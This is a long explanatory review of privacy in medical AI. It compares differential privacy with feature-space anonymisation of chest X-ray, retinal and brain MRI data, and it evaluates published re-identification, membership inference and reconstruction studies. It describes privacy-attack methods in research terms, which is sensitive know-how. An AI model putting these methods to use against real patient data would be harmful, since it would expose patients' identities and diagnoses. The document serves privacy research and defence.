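# Formal privacy guarantees and empirical anonymisation in medical AI: why methods that work on learned features are hard to certify

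## What is released in medical AI, and what could an attacker learn from it?

Medical AI systems learn from patient data. A program that finds pneumonia on chest X-rays, for example, learns from X-rays that radiologists have labelled, and it usually improves with more of them. But many developers have very little data. *Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) reports that most of the AI algorithms the US Food and Drug Administration had approved learned from fewer than 1,000 cases. Hospitals and researchers therefore have good reason to share their scans, numbers computed from the scans, or the finished program.

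Before sharing data, hospitals normally de-identify it by removing names, birth dates, record numbers and other details that point to a person. This does not guarantee that the patient can't be identified, because a chest X-ray without a name still shows one particular person's chest.

Researchers have developed two families of methods to strengthen privacy further. One alters the data, or the features a network has learned from them, until the patient is hard to recognise, and then tests the result by attacking it. The other adds a measured amount of random noise to a computation, which puts a mathematically provable limit on what anyone could learn from the output. The two are hard to compare, partly because they often protect different people.

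### A chest radiograph as 512 numbers

Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues worked with 193,311 chest radiographs (X-ray images) from 45,016 patients. Each radiograph enters their network as a grid of 512 by 512 pixels, or about 262,000 brightness values. The network condenses this grid, layer by layer, into a list of 512 numbers. A small final layer then turns the list into eight probabilities, one for each finding, such as fluid around the left lung or an enlarged heart.

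The encoder is the part of the network that produces the list, and the list is called an embedding, a representation or simply features. The individual 512 numbers need not correspond to anything a doctor would recognise. Embeddings are useful because radiographs with similar abnormalities tend to get similar ones, so another researcher can train a small classifier on them without the images or specialised hardware.

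Diagnostic accuracy is how well the network's predictions agree with the radiologists' labels. The usual measure in this field is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. For example, if two patients with fluid around the left lung score 0.9 and 0.4, and two patients without it score 0.5 and 0.1, there are four possible pairs of one patient with fluid and one without. The network ranks three of the four correctly, so its AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0, however rare the disease is.

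Researchers score attacks in the same way, except that the attack predicts "is the same patient" instead of "has fluid around the lung". For an attack, the hospital hopes for a score of 0.5.

### What leaves the hospital, and whose privacy is at stake

A hospital may release an **altered image**. *LAPIS* (2026), a recent method for chest X-rays, separates a clinical component of the image from a component that reflects the patient's identity, replaces the identity component with a random blend from two other patients, and rebuilds the image. Ideally, the result shows the same disease without showing any real person's chest. The patient in the original X-ray is most obviously at risk, but the two donors are also at risk because the rebuilt image could look like one of them. *LAPIS* therefore includes a filter that rejects any rebuilt image too similar to the source or to either donor.

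A hospital can also keep the radiograph and release only its **embedding**, a list of numbers that an encoder computes from the image. *Generalized Image Embeddings for the MIMIC Chest X-Ray dataset* (Sellergren, Kiraly and colleagues, 2023) provides a list of 4,096 numbers for each of more than 370,000 chest radiographs from a Boston hospital. Researchers can download these embeddings after obtaining credentials and signing a data use agreement. The encoder was trained on 821,544 radiographs from India and the United States.

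A release like this involves both the patients whose radiographs were used to train the encoder and the Boston patients, each of whom has a row in the published file. The rows describe the Boston patients, so the release mainly puts their privacy at risk. In *Quantifying Privacy Risks in Foundation Model Representations of Brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) separated the two groups completely, applying five ready-made encoders to brain scans that none of the five had been trained on. An embedding can still expose someone whose data was not used to train the encoder, because it is computed from that person's scan.

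When a hospital releases a **trained model**, it either shares the network's parameters or only lets outsiders submit a radiograph and see the prediction. Neither form of release includes a table with a row for each patient. The people whose privacy is at risk are those in the training data, because their records shaped the parameters and may have left traces in them. A different person may later submit their own radiograph for diagnosis, and the privacy of that radiograph is a separate matter.

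Lastly, there are **aggregate and synthetic datasets**. An aggregate dataset contains counts and averages, such as the share of patients in each age group with an enlarged heart. A synthetic dataset contains artificial records produced by a generator trained on real ones. No entry in either is supposed to describe an individual real patient, but both are derived from real patients' data and can still compromise those patients' privacy.

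Aggregate statistics often leak information about individuals. The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, traces the problem back to the computer scientists Dinur and Nissim, who showed that an attacker can recover individual records from enough summary statistics. The US Census Bureau later ran a large study of this risk on its own data, which led it to adopt formal privacy protection for the 2020 census. Synthetic image generators have a similar weakness. *Frequency-Calibrated Membership Inference Attacks on Medical Image Diffusion Models* (2025) presents a test of whether a given scan was in a generator's training data, based on how accurately the generator can rebuild that scan. The test requires access to the generator, so an attacker who has only the synthetic images has less information to exploit.

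### Four attacks

Suppose an attacker has obtained a file of 512-number embeddings from one hospital, with no names attached. The encoder is public.

**Linkage** is the matching of two records of the same person. An attacker who has a radiograph from another clinic runs it through the encoder, compares the resulting 512 numbers with every row in the file, and guesses that the closest row comes from the same patient. Bajar and colleagues consider a patient who goes to two clinics, where someone with access to one clinic's scans searches the embeddings that the other has released. The attacker does not need to know who the patient is. If the attacker's radiograph has a name on it, the match becomes re-identification and links everything else in the row to that person.

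**Attribute inference** recovers a fact that the release leaves out. The attacker trains a predictor on some embeddings for which the fact is known, then applies it to the rest. This requires no matching. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hospital that shares embeddings so that others can detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. An attacker may be able to infer from the same embeddings whether a patient had a chest tube, and so learn about past invasive treatment that the hospital never meant to disclose. The attacker could be a partner hospital that knows which of its own patients had tubes.

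Doctors use chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so anyone who knows a patient's diagnosis can already guess whether the patient has a tube. He and colleagues call this imputation and calculate the AUC an attacker could reach from the diagnosis alone. They take the share of patients with a collapsed lung among those who have a tube, subtract the share among those who do not, halve the difference and add 0.5. If the shares were 80% and 30%, the AUC would be 0.75. The embedding's leakage is only what it adds to this guess among patients with the same diagnosis.

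Trained models raise a related difficulty, because a good medical model is supposed to infer things about patients. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough. A model that suggests tuberculosis for this patient is working as intended. If it suggests tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with high blood pressure and knee pain, merely because that patient's tuberculosis was in the training data, it has leaked a medical record. Telling the two apart takes some judgement. When the model they tested predicted HIV from a very low count of one type of immune cell, Tonekaboni and colleagues attributed the prediction to sound medical reasoning. They flagged for further checks a prediction of alcohol abuse for a 48-year-old about whom the input revealed little beyond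 a history of falls.

**Membership inference** is an attack that infers whether a person's data were used to train a model. It works because networks are often slightly more confident about records they were trained on. *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The attacker submits the person's radiograph and gets back, say, a 78% chance of pneumonia. The attacker then compares that confidence with the behaviour of reference models, which can be home-made or downloaded, and judges whether it looks more like the output of a model trained on the radiograph or of one that was not. A single query to the target model can be enough.

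The attacker already has the radiograph and learns only whether the patient was in the training set. How much harm that does depends on who else was in the set. Membership may reveal almost nothing if the model was trained on a general population, but it reveals a cancer diagnosis if every training patient had cancer. Knolle and colleagues point to a published model that uses routine blood tests to predict whether immunotherapy will work against a patient's tumour. Someone with a person's blood results could use the attack to learn that the person has cancer, even if the results themselves look unremarkable. NIST makes the same point about studies of rare diseases.

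**Reconstruction** means rebuilding the record itself, either a radiograph from its embedding or a training image from a trained model. How well it works depends heavily on the attacker's resources. Lee and Kim (2026), in *Keyed Nonlinear Transform*, studied features from a late layer of a standard image network, 25,088 numbers per image. They cite an earlier attack on features from the same depth that had no training data and reached a structural similarity of 0.03, on a scale where 1 means identical images. Their own decoder, trained on 5,000 examples, reached 0.72 on chest X-rays. That score probably overstates how much the decoder recovered, because chest X-rays look rather alike and the score was still 0.65 after Lee and Kim added heavy noise to the features. Text can be recovered much more completely. Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, recovered 94% of text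 passages exactly from the unprotected internal features of GPT-2, an early language model.

Lee and Kim also stress that an attacker can link embeddings by comparing them directly, without reconstructing any image. Showing that a hospital's radiographs cannot be recovered therefore does not rule out linkage.

### Failed attacks and proofs

If the hospital tries all four attacks on its own release and all of them fail, it can make an empirical privacy claim that these attackers, with these tools and this outside information, did not succeed. *LAPIS* makes this kind of claim, using attackers kept separate from the filter that screens its images. Tonekaboni and colleagues describe attacks as lower bounds on leakage. A successful attack proves that at least that much information leaks. If every attack fails, a better attacker might still find something.

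A formal guarantee is a proven upper bound on what any attacker within stated assumptions can learn, including through attacks that nobody has invented yet. Differential privacy, the leading guarantee of this kind, requires a computation to contain enough randomness that each possible result is almost as likely with any one person's data as without it. Anyone who studies the result can therefore learn only a limited amount from that person's participation, whatever their skill or outside knowledge.

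Adding noise does not by itself make a method differentially private, and NIST warns that noise applied in the wrong way can jeopardise privacy. Even when the noise is applied correctly, the guarantee covers only the data that the proof is about. Developers of medical AI mostly apply differential privacy while training a model, which protects the patients in the training data. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that exploit explanations of a model's predictions, warns against assuming broader protection. Some services return each prediction with scores for how much each part of the input mattered, and an attacker who sees the scores may be able to infer the input. Differentially private training does not automatically prevent this, because the new user's input was not in the training data.

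The same applies to embeddings. A hospital could run its radiographs through an encoder whose training was proven to be differentially private, then publish the resulting embeddings. The proof would cover the patients whose scans were used to train the encoder, but not the patients whose embeddings were published.

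## Can patients be recognised from scans and learned features after the names are gone?

Hospitals usually remove patients' names before sharing scans, but this step can fail. In 2017 Google was about to publish 100,000 chest radiographs with the US National Institutes of Health, but cancelled two days beforehand because the institutes warned that the images still contained personal information. Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) recount this episode in *Deep learning-based patient re-identification is able to exploit the biometric nature*, and ask whether a computer can still recognise patients from their anatomy after personal information has been successfully removed.

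### Two chest radiographs, one patient

Researchers trained a network on 800,000 pairs of images from ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest radiographs from 30,805 patients. In half the pairs, both images came from the same patient. The same encoder processes each image, and further layers combine the two outputs into a score for how likely the images are to show the same person. On 100,000 pairs from patients not seen in training, the network had an AUC of 0.994, meaning that a randomly chosen same-patient pair scored higher than a randomly chosen different-patient pair about 99.4% of the time.

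A version of the network recognised 97% of same-patient pairs when the two images were taken less than a year apart, and still recognised 86% when they were taken twelve years apart. New diseases in the later image had almost no effect on recognition. The network also reached an AUC of 0.987 on CheXpert, a different collection, without retraining. Maps of the regions that most influenced its score highlighted the ribs and the outline of the lungs, which suggests that it relied on anatomy.

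Half of the test pairs were true matches, though, a much higher share than an attacker would face. At the threshold Packhäuser and colleagues used, the network wrongly matched 1.8% of different-patient pairs. At that rate, an attacker who compared one radiograph with all 112,120 images would get about 2,000 false matches. Ranking the images by similarity and taking the top one works better. When Packhäuser and colleagues trained a network for ranking, the top image came from the right patient for 99.6% of queries.

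Comparing pixels alone does not reliably identify patients. In *Few-Shot Fingerprinting Subject Re-Identification in 3D-MRI and 2D-X-Ray*, Gaspar Alves, Gorgi Zadeh and colleagues (2025) took one radiograph from each of 20 people and tried to match new radiographs to them. The matches were correct 31% of the time with a standard formula for image similarity and 99% of the time with Packhäuser and colleagues' method. With 1,000 people, the figures were 10% and 98.5%.

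Radiologists are far worse than software at recognising patients from scans. Ethics committees sometimes worry that a doctor will recognise a patient in a de-identified dataset. *Radiologists’ memory as a data protection risk* (Fink, Römer and colleagues, 2026) tested this under conditions that favoured memory. In the main analysis, 33 readers each interpreted ten radiographs labelled with invented names, unaware that a memory test would follow. At least a day later, they saw new radiographs of six of those patients mixed with radiographs of six strangers. They said they remembered half of the returning patients, but also a fifth of the strangers. They correctly recalled the invented name or the patient's place in the first session in only 5 of 396 cases.

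Fink and colleagues calculate that if a dataset of 1,000 radiographs contained one patient the reader had seen before, a feeling of recognition would be right 0.25% of the time. But the readers had spent only a minute or two on each image, and the images came from a public collection. A doctor who treated someone for months might recognise that patient's radiographs more reliably.

### Features that nobody trained to identify patients

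An attacker who has the images can choose any encoder, but one who has only the embeddings is limited to the information that the hospital's encoder preserved. That encoder is often a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data so that others can reuse it for many tasks.

In *Re-identification of patients from imaging features extracted by foundation models*, Nebbia, Kumar and colleagues (2025) used these features to re-identify 40.3% of fundus photographs (images of the back of the eye), 46.3% of optical coherence tomography (OCT) scans (cross-sections of the retina's layers) and 25.9% of chest X-rays. When they trained a network specifically to re-identify patients, the rates rose to 82.3%, 93.9% and 63.7%.

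Engelmann and colleagues (2026) replied in the same journal that these matches were explained by near-identical images rather than by foundation models. Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, summarise the objection as being about near-duplicates in the test set. If a clinic photographs the same eye twice in one visit, a program can match the two pictures by their lighting, framing and camera without recognising the eye. An attacker whose scan comes from another clinic would have no near-duplicate to match.

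Later evidence partly supports this objection. In *Revealing Eye-dentity*, Seibel, Brügge and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to decide whether two sets of OCT features came from the same person, without changing the foundation models that produced the features. On high-resolution scans, the most similar reference belonged to the right person 78% of the time. The result was close to chance when the two scans came from different devices.

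An encoder can still recognise eyes when the test contains no near-duplicate photographs. Vargas Quiros and colleagues trained one to recognise individual eyes and tested it with only one photograph per visit, camera and region of the retina. It ranked the correct eye first, among roughly 4,300 to 8,500 eyes, for 99.7% of queries in a Dutch study, 97.2% in a British one and 97.6% in an American one. Including the near-duplicates changed these figures by less than one percentage point. The encoder also flagged hundreds of photographs in the Dutch data as misfiled, and an expert confirmed 363 of them by comparing the blood vessels.

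So the retina contains enough detail to single out a person among thousands, but it is less clear how much of that detail a general-purpose embedding keeps when the camera changes. Vargas Quiros and colleagues trained their encoder for identification, and the British and American photographs each came from a single type of camera. The Dutch study used several types, but most query photographs could be compared with an earlier one from the same camera.

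### Five encoders and two sets of brain scans

Bajar and colleagues give the most detailed account of what ready-made medical embeddings retain. Their attacker attempts linkage using the public encoder and some brain scans from elsewhere, without the hospital's own scans or any labels for the released embeddings.

Bajar and colleagues tested five encoders on two collections that follow people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy volunteers over time. OASIS-2 has 150 people with two to five visits each, spread over years. MIRIAD has 69 people, scanned at intervals of two weeks to two years. They dropped 185 MIRIAD scans that repeated another scan from the same session, which removed the most obvious near-duplicates.

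Bajar and colleagues treated each scan's embedding in turn as the released one and searched for its closest match among all the other scans in the collection, called the gallery. To compare two embeddings, they took the absolute difference between each pair of corresponding numbers, divided it by the sum of their absolute values, and added up the results. A smaller total means a closer match. Rank-1 accuracy is the share of scans whose closest match came from the same person.

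They also trained a classifier to predict each person's recorded sex from the embedding, and tested it on people outside the training set. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates for women and men) of 50%.

| Encoder and its training | Rank-1, OASIS-2 (150 people) | Rank-1, MIRIAD (69 people) | Sex, OASIS-2 | Sex, MIRIAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AnatCL: brain MRI, guided by anatomy and age | 92.1% | 99.4% | 67.7% | 69.5% |
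| DINO-ViT: everyday photographs | 82.4% | 97.5% | 78.9% | 87.2% |
| 3D-Neuro-SimCLR: brain MRI, telling scans apart | 66.5% | 97.1% | 70.1% | 77.9% |
| Brain-MRI-SSL: brain MRI, telling scans apart | 57.6% | 97.3% | 90.9% | 95.5% |
| SAM-Med3D: outlining organs in medical scans | 13.9% | 77.5% | 86.3% | 88.5% |
| Guessing | 0.7% | 1.4% | 50% | 50% |

None of these encoders was trained to recognise patients, and DINO-ViT was not trained on medical images at all. The encoders also ranked differently on the two risks. AnatCL's features were the easiest to link but revealed the least about sex, while SAM-Med3D's were the hardest to link but revealed the second most. A hospital that tests only for linkage could therefore miss that its features reveal sex.

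Anatomy alone can identify most of the people in OASIS-2 and MIRIAD. When Bajar and colleagues ran the same attack with 15 anatomical measurements from standard brain-mapping software and no learned features, it reached 75.0% on OASIS-2 and 99.9% on MIRIAD. Scanner differences may still contribute to the matches made with learned features. The motivating scenario involves two clinics, but in the experiment the queries and references always came from the same collection.

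### From 150 people to a national archive

These results refute the claim that embeddings are anonymous just because the scans have been removed. The galleries are also a realistic size for some attacks, such as finding a known participant in a study of 150 people. The results provide much weaker evidence about whether patients could be recognised in a national archive.

Suppose one person in 10,000 has a brain scan whose embedding is closer to the query than that of the patient's other scan. A test on 69 or 150 people is too small to detect lookalikes this rare, but an archive of 10 million people would contain about 1,000 of them.

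The success rate in a small gallery also doesn't reliably predict the rate in a larger one, so the rate among millions of people has to be tested directly. The network that Gaspar Alves and colleagues trained themselves identified 99.1% of radiographs among 20 people. If every stranger had the same small, independent chance of scoring higher than the true match, that rate would fall to about 62% among 1,000 people. It fell only to 92.3%, presumably because a few images are hard to match in any gallery and most are easy.

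Rank-1 accuracy also depends on how many scans each person has. When Bajar and colleagues kept only two to five scans per person in MIRIAD, SAM-Med3D's accuracy fell from 77.5% to 59.1%. They therefore report a second measure, linkability, which a hospital can compute before releasing anything. For each pair of scans from the same person, the calculation takes the probability that two scans with that similarity score come from one person and subtracts the probability that they come from different people. Negative results count as zero, and linkability is the average, which lies between 0 and 1. SAM-Med3D's linkability stayed at 0.51 with fewer scans per person. The measure still depends on the similarity formula and on how common true matches are assumed to be.

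Every query in this experiment had a true match in the gallery, whereas an attacker who searches a national archive may not know whether the patient is in it. But age, sex and similar details can rule out most of the archive, so the attacker may not need to search all of it.

### Matching a radiograph to its report

Tayebi Arasteh, Lotfinia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Linkage Precision for Released Medical Vision-Language Models*, measured how much such details help. They considered a hospital that releases chest radiographs but restricts the written reports. In their scenario, an attacker already has a collection of reports and wants to know which radiograph each one describes. The attacker uses a vision-language model, whose separate image and text encoders are trained to give an image and its report similar embeddings.

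An attacker who uses a public model to match images to their reports will usually fail, but can pick out a small group of images for which most matches are correct. Across eight public models and three datasets, the best model, MedSigLIP-448, ranked the correct report first for only 0.40% of images when choosing from 24,587 reports. An attacker can narrow the choice by keeping only reports that match the sex, five-year age band and direction of view published with the image, which left a typical image with 327 candidates. The attacker can also act only on images where the best report scores well ahead of the runner-up. Among the 100 clearest cases, 67.7% of the matches were correct, compared with 3.6% for random guessing among the same candidates.

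The attack needed both the model and the published details. An attacker who used only the details, and picked the images with the fewest candidates, got 25.0% right, while one who used only the model got 2.0% right. Adding the year of the examination, which one dataset publishes, raised the combined attack's accuracy to 99%. With the year added, there were typically only 24 candidates, and guessing would have been right for a fifth of the selected images.

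The 67.7% figure also depends on the attacker's data. It fell to 37.2% when Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues enlarged the collection to 123,100 studies, and to 41.3% when they introduced errors into 5% of the values for each detail. When they removed the correct report for a quarter of the images, about a fifth of the selected matches were wrong for that reason alone. The gap between the best and second-best reports was not a useful sign of these errors.

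Rewording the reports offered little protection. Among the 1,000 clearest cases, MedSigLIP-448 matched 28.7% correctly with the original reports and between 23% and 36% with six edited versions. Replacing each report with a fixed list of 14 findings cut correct matches to 2.0%, but also removed details such as the side of the body and the severity.

Differentially private training did not prevent the attack either. Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues retrained the final layers of another model, BioViL-T, with differential privacy for the training images. On the same dataset, the attack's precision for the 100 clearest cases was 42% with the retrained model, compared with 24% with the original. The guarantee covers only the training images, so this result does not contradict it.

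### Rebuilding an image

Linkage needs a second record of the patient, but a recognisable image rebuilt by an attacker would be more directly revealing. *Reconstructing Training Images from Foundation Model Parameters in the Healthcare Domain*, a study from the machine learning conference ICML 2026, tested an attack that starts from the parameters of a model that a hospital has fine-tuned (trained further) on its own images. The attack first recovers the embeddings of the training images, then tries to turn them back into pictures.

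The study covered sixteen foundation models and seven datasets of X-rays, pathology images and eye images. The first step worked better on X-rays than on the other two, but the second never produced a recognisable image. The study therefore rates the current risk as low. It also found that a simple defence called linear probing stopped the complete attack in every setting. In linear probing, the hospital leaves the foundation model unchanged and trains only a simple final layer.

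The low rating applies to pictures. An attacker who recovers an embedding accurately enough might still use it for linkage, so linear probing seems worth using even while the second step fails.

In *MirrorNet*, Simkó (2026) makes the much stronger claim that a de-identified scan "is, in effect, a photograph of the patient". His system generates a face from a slice of a pelvic CT scan. Simkó had scans of 180 patients but no photographs of them, so he paired each scan with a photograph of someone else from a public collection of faces. He trained the system on most of the pairs and reports that the faces it generated for patients not used in training matched their paired photographs in hair, build, apparent age and skin tone.

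Even a perfect result in this experiment would not show that a scan reveals what its patient looks like, because the pelvis and the face in each pair belong to different people. A new patient's scan should also contain no clue to which stranger's photograph Simkó paired with it, unless he followed some pattern, and he describes none.

The reported error averages 0.163 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A system that ignored the scan and always drew an average face might do equally well. Simkó does not report that comparison, or what happens when the pairs are shuffled. He suggests that the system failed to reproduce facial expressions because the scan and photograph were taken at different times, but this explanation makes little sense when they show different people.

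Head scans can identify patients because they include the face. Bajar and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which Boutet and colleagues rebuilt faces from brain MRI scans and matched them to public photographs. Hospitals can remove the face before sharing a scan, but patients may still be recognisable from the brain. In earlier work, Bajar and colleagues tested four ways of removing the face and re-identified 66% to 73% of people from their brain features.

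### From a match to a name

The matching experiments above linked records but did not recover any patient's name. Linkage becomes identification only when one of the matched records has a name attached.

In a March 2026 commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*, Rui Santos and colleagues argue that linkage is unlikely without deliberate intent and substantial outside data, according to AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*. They also object to treating the prediction of age, sex or ethnicity as identification, The Week reports in *Can AI identify you from medical images?* (2026). They favour continued development, with privacy safeguards built into the models and regular audits.

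Many people do share an age and a sex, but recognition does not have to rely on demographics. Vargas Quiros and colleagues built an eye-recognition encoder that was only weakly predictive of age and sex, yet it still found the right eye among thousands. The fact that recognising a patient takes deliberate intent is not very reassuring either, because privacy protection is largely meant to stop people who are trying to get around it.

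The need for outside data is a better argument. Vargas Quiros and colleagues consider an attack on retinal databases highly unlikely at present, because an attacker would need named retinal images and most of those are kept inside clinics. They also acknowledge that medical data sometimes leak, and they decided to give their encoder only to verified users.

The obstacle is much smaller for anyone who already has named scans, such as staff at a second hospital that treated the same patients. They can also use a named scan to test whether a model was trained on that patient's data, which Hellmich (2026) reports was possible with near-certainty for some patients. A match without a name can still do harm, which is one reason the European Data Protection Board's 2026 guidelines include linkage among their criteria for anonymity. If one release gives a patient's diagnosis and another gives their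 age, hospital and dates of treatment, linking the two combines these details in one record. A named record other than a scan could then be enough to identify the patient.

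## How do feature-space methods try to remove identity, and how well do they do?

Software can recognise patients from the anatomy in their scans. Feature-space anonymisation therefore changes a scan's embedding, or an image rebuilt from that embedding, to make the patient harder to recognise while keeping the diagnosis readable.

Researchers train a network to remove identifying features because nobody can list those features for it to delete. Training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. One part of the loss penalises wrong diagnoses, and another penalises images in which the patient is still recognisable. The methods differ mainly in how they measure recognisability and in what they let the network change.

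### Training against an identity classifier

In adversarial training, one classifier predicts the disease from an embedding and another predicts the patient's identity from the same embedding. Both classifiers are trained to be accurate, but the encoder that produces the embedding is trained to raise the first one's accuracy and lower the second's.

The usual tool for removing identity from features is the gradient reversal layer. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) introduced it to help a classifier trained on one kind of image work on another kind. The method trains features from which a second classifier cannot tell the two kinds apart. If the second classifier predicts the patient instead, the same procedure trains the features to carry less information about identity.

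Ordinary training computes a gradient for each parameter, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased, and then moves the parameter the other way. The reversal layer sits between the encoder and the identity classifier. It passes the embedding forward unchanged, but on the way back it multiplies the gradient by −λ, where λ is a positive number that the researcher chooses. The identity classifier therefore keeps improving while the encoder moves to make it worse:

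new parameter = old parameter − step size × (disease gradient − λ × identity gradient)

Suppose that increasing an encoder parameter would raise the disease loss at a rate of 0.2 and the identity loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the bracket equals 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3, so training increases the parameter. This makes the diagnosis slightly worse but increases the error in identifying the patient by more.

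This objective rewards mistakes by one classifier, and fooling that classifier does not prove that a different one would fail. Careful studies therefore measure privacy with new attackers. *NeuroPriv* (2026), for example, trains features of EEG recordings (the brain's electrical activity) against three classifiers, for identity, age group and gender. It then discards them and trains separate attackers on the features it would release.

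In *Privacy-Net*, Kim, Dolz and colleagues (2019) trained an encoder that turns a brain MRI scan into a distorted image, which a hospital could send to an outside server for analysis. The server's network labels the types of brain tissue. During training, an adversarial network compares two distorted scans and predicts whether they show the same patient.

On undistorted scans, a network of this kind was right 95.3% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. The adversary used in training ended at 52.0%. When Kim and colleagues froze the encoder and trained a new network on its output, the new network reached 59.8%. Its margin over guessing was about five times the adversary's, though they took the result as evidence of robustness because it was far below 95.3%. The overlap between the predicted and true tissue maps, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.848 to 0.812. Weighting identity a hundred times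 more heavily lowered the new network's accuracy to 51.3% and the overlap to 0.684.

Some methods train against a fixed recognition model. *Towards All-in-One Medical Image Re-Identification* (2025) describes a network that edits a radiograph to make it dissimilar to the original according to such a model, while keeping its medical features similar. Rank-1 accuracy, the share of closest matches that were correct, fell from 91.5% to 21.2%, while disease classification accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. Four other recognition models correctly matched 12% to 16% of the edited images. However, all five models were trained on ordinary radiographs, and a real attacker could train on edited ones.

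### Replacing the identity part

Disentanglement is meant to put identity and disease into separate parts of the embedding, so that a hospital can replace the identity part and keep the disease part. In *Anonymizing Medical Case-Based Explanations through Disentanglement*, Montenegro and Cardoso (2023) wanted to explain the output of diagnostic software by showing the doctor a similar past scan from another patient.

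Their encoder produces three lists of numbers, for identity, for disease and for everything else needed to redraw the image. To keep the lists independent, training replaces one of them with the corresponding list from another patient, redraws the image and encodes it again. The loss is low if the new encoding matches the other patient's values for the replaced list and the original values for the other two. Two classifiers make sure that the identity list identifies the patient and the disease list predicts the disease. A second network then generates identity lists that resemble no patient in the training data, and one of these replaces the patient's real identity list.

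Montenegro and Cardoso measure privacy by the accuracy of an identity-recognition network. On chest radiographs, it recognised the original patient in 10.6% of anonymised images, compared with 77.2% of real ones. Accuracy at detecting fluid around the lungs fell from 81.7% to 78.4%. The identity network also mistook unrelated patients for the original about 14% of the time, so 10.6% is no higher than its rate of false matches. But the network was a fairly weak recogniser even on real images, and it appears to have guided the training.

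### Moving and averaging latent codes

An image generator draws a picture from a list of numbers called a latent code. Latent projection finds the code that would make the generator reproduce a given scan, then changes that code to make the patient harder to identify from the generated image.

*Generative Medical Image Anonymization Based on Latent Code Projection and Optimization* (Li, Ayache and Delingette, 2025) adjusts the latent code of each radiograph separately while keeping every network fixed. One loss uses an identity network to measure similarity to the original and penalises any similarity above a set limit. The other penalises changes in the features that a diagnostic network computes. A disease classifier trained on the altered images reached an AUC of 0.737 on real ones, compared with 0.774 for a classifier trained on real images.

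In the reported tests, the attacker never matched an altered radiograph to its original, but it still recognised 79.8% of the pairs of altered radiographs that came from the same patient. Anyone who identified one altered image could therefore find many of that patient's other altered images.

The first result is weaker than it looks because the attacker was trained only on real images. When Li and colleagues regenerated the radiographs without trying to hide identity, the attacker accepted only 7.5% of the true matches. Much of its failure must therefore come from its lack of training on generated images.

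A related approach averages images from several patients. *k-SALSA* (Jeon, Park and colleagues, 2023) sorts retinal photographs into groups of k similar images, averages each group's latent codes, adjusts the result to restore fine details such as small haemorrhages, and releases one image per group. This satisfies k-anonymity, which requires that the subject of each released record be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 other people. But Jeon and colleagues point out that k-anonymity does not directly imply privacy, since an attacker might infer individual images from their average.

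Jeon and colleagues tested this by asking an attacker to pick out the photographs that had gone into each average. With groups of ten from one of their two datasets, the attacker's choices were right 84% of the time with pixel averaging and 1% of the time with *k-SALSA*, although both methods are formally 10-anonymous. The 1% figure applies only if the attacker lacks the encoder. They estimate that an attacker who had it would reach 50%, because the encoder would lead to the right neighbourhood of similar images, and half of those in this test were true members.

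A classifier trained on 300 averages graded diabetic eye disease correctly 67.3% of the time, nearly as often as one trained on 300 real photographs (70.0%). But a hospital needs 3,000 photographs to make 300 averages, and a classifier trained on 1,500 real photographs reached 77.1%.

### Bending the anatomy

In *Deep Learning-based Anonymization of Chest Radiographs*, Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2022) trained PriCheXy-Net to warp the original radiograph. The network outputs a sideways and a vertical shift for every pixel. A fixed factor limits the size of the shifts, and blurring them makes neighbouring pixels move together, so the result still looks like a chest.

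Two other networks supply the loss and continue training alongside the network that bends the image. One predicts fourteen findings from the bent image, and its errors raise the loss. The other compares the bent image with a real radiograph, and the loss also rises when it matches the two to the same patient.

Packhäuser and colleagues measured privacy as the AUC of a recognition network retrained on warped images. As they allowed larger shifts, this AUC fell from 0.818 on unaltered radiographs to 0.747, 0.643 and 0.577, while the diagnostic AUC fell from 0.805 to 0.804, 0.793 and 0.762. Privacy-Net, which they adapted to chest radiographs for comparison, reduced the recognition AUC to 0.498, which is chance level, but it also reduced the diagnostic AUC to 0.575. A method can always defeat an attacker by ruining the image, so a privacy score means little without the diagnostic score.

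### Compressing identity away

Tian, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Semantics versus Identity* that making one network hide identity and preserve information about disease at the same time works badly because the two goals conflict. They remove identity first, then restore the medical content.

The method first blanks out the regions of the image that contribute most to recognition. It then recovers medical information from the original image with a foundation model. Since the model's features also contain identity, the method compresses them into whole-number codes, using a loss that rewards both accurate reconstruction and a short total length in bits. This follows the principle of minimum description length, which holds that the best description of data is the shortest. A strong penalty on length discourages storing the same information twice, so identity and disease tend to end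 up in different codes. Another network finds the codes needed to predict the patient's identity. The method discards these codes, and an image generator produces a new scan from what remains.

Tian and colleagues report privacy as an attacker's rank-1 accuracy. They adjusted each method until that accuracy was 10%, then compared diagnostic performance. On ChestX-ray14, their own method had an AUC of 0.737, compared with 0.848 for the original images and 0.663 for the best alternative. Two adversarial methods scored 0.618 and 0.595, about the same as blurring the image. Performance fell more on finer tasks, such as outlining abnormalities on chest radiographs, where the overlap score dropped from 0.529 to 0.280.

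Tian and colleagues also estimate that 44% of the information in the X-ray features, and 55% in the retinal ones, relates to identity. These percentages count only the bits that their network marked as identity, so the other bits could still reveal identity too. The attacker had a different design from the recognition network used in training, which makes the test fairer, but they do not describe retraining the attacker on protected images.

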